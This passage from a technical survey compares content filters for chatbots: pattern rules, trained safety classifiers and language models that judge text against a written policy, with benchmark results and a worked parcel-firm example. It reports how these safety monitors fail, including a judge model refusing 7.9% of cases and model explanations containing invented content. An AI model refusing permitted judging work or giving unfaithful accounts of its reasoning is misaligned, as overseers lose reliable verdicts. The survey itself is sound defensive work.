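Tools therefore combine entropy with other evidence. The automation platform ByteChef also requires a string to be long and to mix character types, such as capitals and digits. Its least strict setting omits the entropy test. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) combines entropy with known key formats and the name next to the value, because a random string after "client_secret =" is much more likely to be a credential than one in the name of an image file.

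### What rules do well

Pattern rules are fast. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested four ways of removing personal data from 100 invented résumés. Regular expressions took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per résumé. Designs that added a model for finding names took 13 to 38 milliseconds, and a typical call to the main language model took 9,120 milliseconds. Even the slowest design added only 0.4% to the wait, so speed is a weak reason to prefer rules in a chat. Speed matters more when a filter runs on every keystroke or on millions of stored documents.

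The rules removed 800 of the 900 pieces of personal data. All 100 misses were the names of referees, one in each résumé. The filter caught the applicants' own names only because the system supplied them in advance. The rules caught every phone number, address and date of birth, but they would probably miss some elsewhere, since a program had generated every résumé in the same layout, with US formats that the patterns covered.

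A rule also gives the same answer every time, and its log can record exactly why it matched, for example that the card pattern matched characters 12 to 30 and the checksum passed. An auditor can confirm that by hand. Developers told François and colleagues that it is often unclear why a trained filter blocked something. *SecretSifter* uses both approaches. It first sorts real credentials from false alarms, then uses fixed rules to set the severity, so the rating does not vary with a model's output.

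Rules are the best choice for checking exact facts. A short piece of code can confirm that a refund is below the firm's limit, or that a crisis message contains the right hotline number. A character-by-character comparison will catch a wrong digit in a phone number that a language model may miss.

### Patterns that run slowly

A badly written regular expression can take a very long time on some inputs. *A Literature and Engineering Review of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example `(aa*)*`. The inner part matches one or more a's, and the outer star allows any number of such groups. If the pattern has to match the whole of "aaab", the engine can group the three a's in four ways (aaa, aa+a, a+aa and a+a+a), all of which fail at the b. Each additional a doubles the number of groupings, so 30 a's have more than 500 million. A simple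 backtracking engine tries every one before reporting that the text does not match.

Slower growth can still bring down a service. In July 2019 the internet company Cloudflare added a firewall rule that overloaded its processors worldwide and caused a 27-minute outage. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the problem to `.*.*=.*`, which matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. The engine needed 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 when 20 x's followed the equals sign. For 20 x's with no equals sign, it took 4,067 steps to find no match. Cloudflare had meant to run the rule in a trial mode that blocks nothing, but even in that mode the firewall has to check all traffic against the rule. The company's tests checked which requests the rule caught but did not measure its processor use.

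Ken Thompson published a solution in 1968. His method reads the text once, tracking every point in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. It never goes back, so the time it takes grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Engines of this kind support fewer features. Many lack the test for a neighbouring digit suggested above for card numbers, so programmers have to write that test as ordinary code.

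Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the standard engines of Go and Rust use Thompson's approach, while Python's had no protection. A developer who writes a filter in Python should install a linear-time engine or set a time limit on each match. Limiting message length is not enough, because a few dozen characters can make matching against `(aa*)*` extremely slow.

### Form and meaning

Card numbers and access keys suit pattern rules because their characters largely determine what they are. Meaning is harder to match by pattern. People can express a threat, for example, in countless ways, and a word list can only approximate them. Names fall in between. "Greta Fontaine" and "Northwind Logistics", both from the invented résumés, are each two capitalised words, and their form doesn't show which is a person.

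Suppose a parcel firm flags any message containing "kill you" as a threat to staff.

| Message | Is the customer making a threat? | Does the rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill you" | Yes | Yes |
| "You won't live to see tomorrow" | Yes | No |
| "It wouldn't kill you to reply" | No | Yes |
| "Your driver told my son 'I'll kill you'" | No, the customer is reporting one | Yes |
| "Te voy a matar" (Spanish for "I'm going to kill you") | Yes | No |

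The firm could add more phrases and a Spanish list, but exceptions are harder to write. If the rule skipped any message with "not" shortly before the phrase, it would also skip "I'm not joking, I'll kill you". The message about the driver also needs staff attention, but for a different reason.

Shorter entries also match parts of harmless words. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its filter found an obscene word inside the town's name. A rule for "kill" would match "skill" and "painkiller". Requiring a word boundary on both sides prevents this but misses "killed" and "killing", so someone has to add those forms separately. People can also evade a word list by disguising what they write.

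For these reasons, it is usually better to review a word-list match than to block it automatically. Staff can do the review, as they did with Bloom and colleagues' list of suicide-related words, or a language model can. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses patterns to find possible credentials and a language model to identify the real ones.

### Keeping rules and word lists up to date

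Word lists need updating as slang changes and products get new names, and each language needs its own entries and word endings. Patterns that match a format also need local versions. Those written by Yashwant and colleagues cover US phone numbers and postcodes, so a firm in India would need others. Large rule sets can take constant work. Cloudflare had 3,868 firewall rules in 2019 and handled 476 change requests in 60 days, although attacks on websites probably change faster than the vocabulary of a customer-service chat.

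Lists of exceptions need as much care as lists of banned words. In the résumé test, the name-finding model wrongly labeled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so Yashwant and colleagues added a short list of words the filter should never treat as names. That works for warehouse résumés, but in a product where customers mention colleagues or relatives called Jack, the same exception would leave those names unmasked.

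A correction can also break something that worked before. Mishra's first repair of the hyphen fault looked reasonable but made two rules fail completely on a case they had previously handled. Only a rerun of the full test set revealed the failure. A firm should therefore store, for each entry, at least one message it must catch and one it must let through, and run all of them after every change, with a limit on processing time.

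Someone also has to remove entries. Lists tend to grow because a missed threat gives staff an obvious reason to add a word, while a customer whose harmless message was held back may never find out why. Counting correct and false matches for each entry shows which words take up more staff time than they are worth.

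## Trained classifiers with fixed categories

A trained classifier can recognise "You won't live to see tomorrow" as a threat even if nobody has written a rule for that sentence. It learns from labelled examples which combinations of words tend to express a threat, so it can handle new wordings that resemble the examples closely enough.

### How developers make a classifier

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes each step in building a family of filters from the team behind the Qwen language models. The team first defined nine categories, including violence, personal information and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The definition of the suicide category covers content that advocates, encourages or explains self-harm, but it does not clearly cover a message from a support-app user who writes that they want to die.

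The team then collected 1.19 million prompts and replies, some of them synthetic. To get varied prompts about explosives, it asked a language model to use particular words, such as "TNT" and "black powder". It also paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. Chat models rarely write harmful replies, so the team generated them with base models, which have not had safety training.

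Several Qwen models voted on the labels. Their votes agreed with human labels with an F1 above 0.9 on a small test sample, but the classifier can still learn any mistake that most of the models make.

During training, the classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the training program calculates a loss from p, the probability of the correct label:

loss = −ln p

The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss across all examples, so the mix of examples affects the result. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples, their classifier let more borderline text through.

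The team used this effect to find borderline cases. It trained a strict version and a loose version on different mixes of data, and labelled a text "controversial" when the two versions disagreed. Operators can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on the test set. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the public test set Aegis, but 68.9 and 82.8 on ToxicChat, another public set. The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test set. An operator would need labelled messages from its own product to make that choice.

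### How a generative classifier produces a score

Qwen3Guard's main version is generative, meaning that it writes its verdict as text. Like other language models, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and first calculates a probability for every token it could write next. If a classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe", an operator can calculate a score from those two probabilities:

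score = P("unsafe") ÷ [P("unsafe") + P("safe")]

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Choosing the more likely of the two words is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

The model outputs its verdict before the category, so this score covers all kinds of harm together. An operator cannot use it to set a low threshold for self-harm and a high one for rude language.

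### How an encoder scores many categories at once

An encoder processes a whole text at once and produces numbers instead of writing an answer. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that works in four steps:

1. A program puts the names of the possible labels in front of the text, with a marker before each label.
2. The encoder processes the labels and text together, producing a list of numbers at each marker that reflects both the label and the text.
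3. A small network turns each list into one raw score, s.
4. For a choice between two labels, such as safe and unsafe, the program converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the 14 categories of harm, it converts each score separately:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

A raw score of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, and a score of −1 becomes 0.27. Because each category has its own probability, a message that threatens a driver and reveals the driver's address can score highly for both violence and privacy. GLiGuard uses a threshold of 0.5 for every category, but an operator could set a separate threshold for each.

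GLiGuard labels a prompt unsafe if its general verdict is unsafe or if it detects any category of harm, so checking the categories can add flags but not remove them. Adding this check raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of clearly harmful prompts but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation test set.

The table compares GLiGuard with larger, generative classifiers. The F1 scores are averages over five test sets for prompts and four for replies. The times are for a 64-token text on one A100 GPU.

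| Classifier | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 26 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | Not measured |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 426 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | Not measured |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 85 ms |

Model size explains only part of the difference in speed. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard but took a fifth of the time, because it outputs a single "Yes" or "No" while Qwen3Guard outputs a longer, structured answer. GLiGuard took 43 milliseconds for 512 tokens, within the 50-millisecond limit mentioned earlier, but 73 milliseconds for 1,024.

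One test set, SafeRLHF, brings GLiGuard's average for replies closer to those of the best large classifiers. GLiGuard scored 84.5 on it, and the next best classifier scored 70.5. On the other three sets, GLiGuard averaged 82, against 89 for Qwen3Guard and 88 for WildGuard. Its worst result was on XSTest, which includes harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

GLiGuard's mistakes on prompts show a similar weakness. It labelled a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and it missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels. For example, one test set labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe.

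### Earlier classifiers

Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, and its users will get no direct help moving to another service.

OpenAI still offers its moderation service, which is free for text and images. For each category, the service returns a score and a yes-or-no answer, along with an overall flag. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the current model, which is based on GPT-4o and whose scores OpenAI calibrated as probabilities. *Moderations*, the technical reference, lists a version dated September 2024 and a "latest" option. The dated version is the better choice for a developer who has chosen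 thresholds carefully, since a model update could change the scores.

According to Zaratiana and colleagues, Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, introduced training a language model to sort prompts and replies by a list of risks. Meta has since released several more versions, including Llama Guard 4 in 2025. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured an average F1 on public prompt tests of 69.7 for the first version and 78.9 for Llama Guard 3.

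### What the training examples leave out

A classifier often fails on harmful requests unlike those in its training data. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request could be about deceiving investors. A classifier whose training data used the word only in connection with hair is unlikely to flag the request.

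Choi and colleagues built ExpGuard, a classifier for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. They also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless prompts. Three language models from different companies then labelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category. About 20,000 of the 57,000 training examples came from the three fields.

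On 2,275 specialised test items, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3 for prompts, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, the next best. Retraining ExpGuard without the specialised examples reduced its score to 85.3, so nearly all of its lead came from those examples. For replies, ExpGuard scored 92.7 and Aegis-Guard, the next best, scored 87.2. Removing the specialised examples lowered ExpGuard's reply score by only 0.7 points, probably because recognising that a model has refused a request takes less specialist knowledge.

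Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service both scored below 1 on the specialised prompts, largely because their categories don't fit these prompts. A polite question about hiding losses, for example, is neither toxic nor violent. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the scores don't measure the kind of harm such a question involves.

ExpGuard may score lower with real customers than on its own test, because the same process produced its training and test prompts, and experts checked only the financial test items.

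### How far one test result carries over

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on whole dialogues. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On synthetic dialogues built from templates, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992. On 750 harmful dialogues, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless chats, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.997.

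The fall is too large to be chance, as the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard 3 runs from 0.643 to 0.741. Two classifiers can therefore score equally well on one set of dialogues and very differently on another.

GPT-4 wrote most of the harmful dialogues, so the result does not show that Llama Guard 3 fails on human writing. The dialogues come from *CoSafe*, for which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into dialogues and edited them by hand when GPT-4 refused. The last question in these dialogues refers to its subject indirectly, for instance as "a person with this condition". Llama Guard 3 may have failed to connect such phrases with the earlier messages.

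Qwen3Guard's 0.997 is also hard to interpret. The harmful and harmless dialogues come from different sources, so a classifier could separate them by style or topic. Mishra and colleagues found that in the original collection, the gradual attacks all had three user messages and the comparison dialogues had one, so counting messages gave a perfect AUROC. They removed this cue by choosing harmless chats with three messages, but other cues may remain. Qwen3Guard's training data may also include some of the same prompts, since Yu and colleagues took theirs from a public dataset and the Qwen team does not list all of its sources.

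*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian scored only 6.5 points lower.

The dialogue study does not help an operator choose a threshold either. It reports that both classifiers wrongly flagged every harmless chat when set to catch 90% of the harmful dialogues. For Qwen3Guard, that contradicts the AUROC of 0.997, because the AUROC could not have been above 0.95 if recall had stayed below 90% until the classifier flagged every harmless chat.

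### Why a new category means new labels

Suppose a parcel firm's classifier has one category for violence, and the firm wants to separate customers who threaten staff from customers who report threats by a driver. The old training examples have the same label for both, so someone must relabel them. If the firm only added new examples, the classifier would learn from contradictory labels. After retraining, the firm has to recalibrate the scores and choose new thresholds. It should also retest the other categories, because they share the same parameters.

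Some changes are easier if a classifier scores each category separately, because an operator can ignore an unneeded category or treat two as one. If the classifier gives a single score for all harms, ignoring a category is harder because that category still affects the score.

GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard both receive category names or definitions along with the text, and an operator can edit these. But both models were trained on one set of categories, and Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests with other sets to future work, so an edited definition may not change the verdicts as intended.

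Retraining a classifier to add a category can be quick. *Safety Reconstructed* describes training a classifier with 8 billion parameters on 40,000 examples in under seven hours, using a single graphics processor. Deciding what the new category covers and checking the labels will often take longer.

### An attempt to rely less on surface cues

That classifier, LLaDA-Guard, is an attempt to stop a few suspicious words from deciding the verdict. An ordinary generative classifier only has to predict the right label, so it can learn to react to a phrase such as "credit card details" and ignore the rest of the message. LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of the words and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

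score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

The classifier flags text that scores above zero. If the words are three times as likely under the unsafe label as under the safe one, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. That corresponds to a 75% probability that the text is unsafe if safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing mosquitoes, compared with 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 23% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, and all three sizes of ShieldGemma also flagged fewer than LLaDA-Guard, but these classifiers had lower F1 scores on tests that mixed harmful and harmless texts.

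LLaDA-Guard's verdicts on replies also depend less on the prompt than Qwen3Guard's do. When researchers moved the same safe replies from safe prompts to unsafe ones, LLaDA-Guard's rate of unsafe verdicts rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard showed almost no change because they use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. Developers can therefore fix this problem without LLaDA-Guard's method.

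LLaDA-Guard barely leads in overall accuracy, with an average F1 of 84.9 against 84.8 for WildGuard. When its developers had the same model predict the label directly, F1 fell by about four points. That comparison gives LLaDA-Guard's new method an advantage, because the developers had trained the model to reconstruct text.

The method needs more computation because the default setting makes six predictions, three under each label. It also still depends on its training data. LLaDA-Guard learned only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so a firm that wanted a category for threats to staff would have to label examples and train it again. Its developers tested it only in English.

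## Language models that read a written policy

A parcel firm whose filter is a policy-reading model can write one more rule to add a category for threats by its drivers. The filter applies the rule to the next message, and the firm doesn't have to relabel examples or retrain the model.

### What the model receives and returns

The prompt for such a filter contains a policy and the text to judge. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers two models built for this job, divides a policy into four parts: instructions (including the exact form of the answer), definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and short examples from both sides of the line. An invented policy for the parcel firm might read:

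> Instructions: Judge the customer's latest message. If a rule applies, return 1 and the rule's number. Otherwise return 0.
>
> Definition: A threat is a statement that the speaker will hurt someone.
>
> Rule T1: The customer threatens a member of staff.
>
> Allowed: Complaints, insults and figures of speech.
>
> Examples: "I'll be waiting for your driver with a bat" is 1, T1. "This delay is killing me" is 0.

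Suppose a customer writes "Your driver told my son 'I'll kill you'". The firm then adds a second rule, T2: "The customer reports that a member of staff threatened someone."

| Policy | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T1 only | 0 | The customer is quoting a threat, not making one |
| T1 and T2 | 1, T2 | The customer reports a threat by a driver |

The model is the same in both cases. Its answer includes the rule's number, so the firm's software can send T1 messages to security and T2 messages to whoever investigates drivers.

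The firm can also ask the model for a one-sentence explanation, and many models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Staff should not assume that this reasoning is accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can contain invented content that does not match the policy in the prompt.

A policy-reading model may also let through anything the policy leaves out. "If this isn't fixed today I'm going to kill myself" gets a 0 under both versions above, because neither has a rule about suicide. *SingGuard* describes this as a consequence of tying the verdict to the supplied policy. A firm therefore has to write rules for risks unrelated to its business, or start from someone else's policy. OpenAI has published several policies for products that teenagers use, on topics such as dangerous challenges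 and age-restricted goods.

### General models and specialised ones

Any capable general language model can act as the judge with a suitable prompt. Developers have also trained smaller models to follow whatever policy they are given, and a firm can run these models on its own computers.

One such family, gpt-oss-safeguard, comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI modelled it on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In one test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5-thinking. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. On the public test set ToxicChat, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 79.3, slightly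 below GPT-5-thinking's 81.0. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard at the classifier's own task.

DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, has versions with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator has 4 billion parameters and also judges images. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that the model uses a built-in list of categories when the prompt contains no policy, so it can work as either a trained classifier or a policy-reading one.

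*Shieldstral* (2026) further weakens the distinction between models that read a written policy and generative classifiers. Its model reads a question in ordinary language, such as "Does this content promote violence?", but writes no explanation. Its score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as a generative classifier's does. To make the model's answer depend on the question, its developers paired the same harmful text with two questions, one about the harm it contained and one about a similar harm it did not contain.

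Training on many different policies can help a model apply unfamiliar ones. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small general model. Its F1 score on unfamiliar policies was 26.7 before any extra training, 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data, and 75.4 after training on thousands of varied policies.

### Tests with unfamiliar policies

Those scores come from DynaBench, a test set of 543 dialogues between users and chatbots. People planned each dialogue, including how the chatbot would follow or break the rules, and language models helped write it. The policies have 1 to 91 rules on matters such as discounts, returns and tone, and none of the rules appear in DynaGuard's training data.

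| Model | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without DynaGuard's training | 60.7 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did badly because their training covered a fixed set of harms. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the rules under a new category called "Policy Violations", but the model made little use of them.

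DynaGuard only narrowly beat GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of how it compares with current general models. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports a newer test with changing policies, in which Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters, scored 88.8 and the best specialised model, with 4 billion, scored 88.2. The main benefit of specialised training now seems to be that a smaller, cheaper model can filter about as well as a larger one.

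Specialised models also tend to score lower on tests other than their developers' own. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, describe a different model with the same name that was 89.3% accurate on their test set but 71.8% on DynaBench.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DynaBench often tests ordinary instruction-following, with rules such as "Never use emojis". Their own benchmark, SafePyramid, has 1,000 invented conversations on subjects such as fraud, privacy and defamation, each with policies at the three levels of difficulty described earlier. At the first level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. About half are distractors, meaning rules on the same topic as the conversation that nothing in it breaks. The second level adds exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter, bringing the average to 29 rules. The third level uses invented concepts so that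 the model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

The table repeats GPT-5.5's scores for naming exactly the right set of broken rules and adds the scores of two specialised models. In the one-rule-at-a-time test, the researchers organised the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, then asked about that rule separately.

| Model | How it received the rules | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
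|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On policies with exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. It can apply many of the rules but fails to account for how they interact. A firm with a small model could therefore check each rule separately, though a policy with 29 rules would need 29 requests for each conversation. Someone would also have to work out in advance which exceptions belong to which rule.

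These scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when it received whole policies, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. A firm that uses a general model as a judge has to decide what to do with messages the model refuses to judge. Letting them through would be risky, because a model is probably most likely to refuse when the content is disturbing.

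### Matching the topic instead of the event

One SafePyramid distractor forbids a chatbot from giving "exact time periods or exact deletion deadlines" for biometric data. In the conversation, the chatbot suggests deleting the data "after the event, perhaps". GPT-5.5 wrongly classified this as a violation because the rule and the reply were both about deletion, and it failed to account for the word "exact". This kind of mistake accounted for 58% of the GPT-5.5 distractor errors that Zhang and colleagues examined.

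Distractors nevertheless caused few of the errors on independent rules. For many models, more than 90% of these errors came from the other rules, where the conversation gave clear evidence for or against a violation. These errors often had a similar cause, though. For example, one rule said the chatbot must not suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot had said that "some might argue" this but that most guidelines rule it out, and GPT-5.5 counted the remark as a violation. It matched the wording of the rule without accounting for who held the view or whether the chatbot agreed with it.

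The customer's message quoting a driver's threat can mislead a filter in the same way. A policy-reading model should handle it better than a word list, but the firm should test the model on such messages. Quotations, denials and near misses also make good examples for the policy.

A model can also apply an exception when its conditions aren't met. In one case, an exception covered only users who asked exclusively about the ethics of a question. The user had also asked for practical criteria, but GPT-5.5 applied the exception because one message was about ethics. Similarly, if a shop allows refunds without a receipt "only for faulty goods", a model might apply that exception because the customer mentions a fault in a different order.

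### Order and wording

The order of the rules should not affect a verdict unless the policy gives that order a meaning. Li and colleagues tested several small models with each policy's rules in their original order, reversed and shuffled. When the order changed, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points, while a version of it that reasons first gained 0.4. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points, so the original order is not always the best one. Individual verdicts can also change without affecting average accuracy if the changes cancel out. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was the most consistent of the four models, with a consistency score of only 89%.

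A second experiment tested whether models' verdicts depend on the rule that was broken. Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases and its reasoning version in 82%, but DynaGuard switched in only 36%. In the other cases, DynaGuard was apparently reacting to the conversation itself or to the remaining rules. Li and colleagues ran these experiments to argue for their own filter, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in others. However, the deletion test is simple enough for any firm to repeat. If a filter cites rule T2, staff can delete T2 and check whether the verdict changes.

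In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy changes a language model's verdicts. The models read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether the actions were safe. Three people checked that each rewritten policy meant the same as the original. Language models sometimes change their answer even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted it from their results. Equivalent rewrites still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts in the four small, inexpensive models they tested. In three of the four, moving exceptions out of the rules and into a section at the start changed the most verdicts.

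In Weng and colleagues' figures, judges reacted much more strongly to real changes in strictness than to changes in wording that didn't alter the meaning, although the paper concludes that the two reactions were about equal. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the right direction, compared with 9.1% for changes in wording. The wording effect still matters, since many of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger and newer model, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than when it received the same prompt again, so a stronger judge may solve much of this problem.

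As with pattern rules, a firm should rerun its saved test messages after every edit, including edits that only tidy up the policy.

### Written rules or examples

Instead of writing rules, a firm could show the model past decisions and let it work out the pattern. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on posts from the social network Bluesky. They collected four sets of 1,000 posts and labelled every post by hand. One set was a random sample, in which 2.7% of posts were harmful.

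In the first method, each model received Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long. In the second, it received ten posts from each category that Bluesky's moderators had labelled, along with ten safe posts. The table gives F1 on the random posts when the examples were the most typical posts in each category.

| Model | Written policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
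| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. It made no false alarms but caught only 12% of the harmful posts, while Gemini 3.5 caught 67%.

The set contains only about 27 harmful posts, so catching one more raises recall by nearly 4 percentage points. The small differences between rules and examples therefore mean little, though the lead over Bluesky's system is harder to attribute to chance. The examples may also have been at a disadvantage because they came from Bluesky's moderators, and the researchers judged 16% of the posts in their sample of moderated content to be harmless.

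Written rules were faster and cheaper than examples. Examples roughly tripled the cost of the commercial models and made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower, because every request then included many extra images. The gap would probably be smaller for a customer-service bot whose examples were short texts.

The models did better with detailed rules than with short definitions. Given only a sentence or so on each category, they flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's early tests, which suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can handle about 10,000. OpenAI also found that accuracy drops slightly with each additional policy in the prompt. It makes sense to include details that settle likely disputes, even if they lengthen the policy,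 but rules for unrelated risks may belong in a separate request.

Longer rules don't help if their terms are vague. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority in a conflict and sending unclear cases to a person. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. Gemma 4's explanations tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5's tended to cite the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. A different model would not fix that, because the policy does not define rudeness clearly enough for people to agree.

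Majumdar and colleagues also gave Bluesky's policy to specialised safety models. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Shieldstral had an F1 of 0.13 and flagged 34% of the posts, although it had scored 91.3% on its developers' test of new categories. That test used a single short question for each item, so the model had probably not been trained on anything like a 3,000-word policy.

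### Whether reasoning first improves the verdict

Writing out its reasoning lets a model check each rule before it answers. Nemotron 3.5 is convenient for testing the effect of this because users can switch reasoning on and off. Singh and colleagues measured its F1 score with and without reasoning on nine groups of custom policies.

| Subject of the policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
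| Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Injected instructions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Games | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publishing | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.85 with or without reasoning, so an operator who relied on it would miss the differences between groups. Reasoning helped in five groups and hurt in three, with the largest gain for games and the largest loss for film.

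Reasoning raised DynaGuard-8B's score on DynaBench by only 0.6 points. It lowered the score of GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained to reason about ordinary safety categories, from 51.1 to 22.0, probably because the model reasoned about general harm instead of the rules in the prompt.

Reasoning helps more when rules interact. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, using a score that gives credit for near matches. The higher setting made little difference on independent rules, but it added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 on policies with invented concepts. Qwen3-4B's reasoning version also did better in the deletion test, which is consistent with this pattern. A firm whose policy is a short list of separate rules can probably leave reasoning off, while one with many exceptions should test both settings on its own messages.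 *AdaGuard* describes a model that learns to reason only where it seems worthwhile.

### Delay and cost

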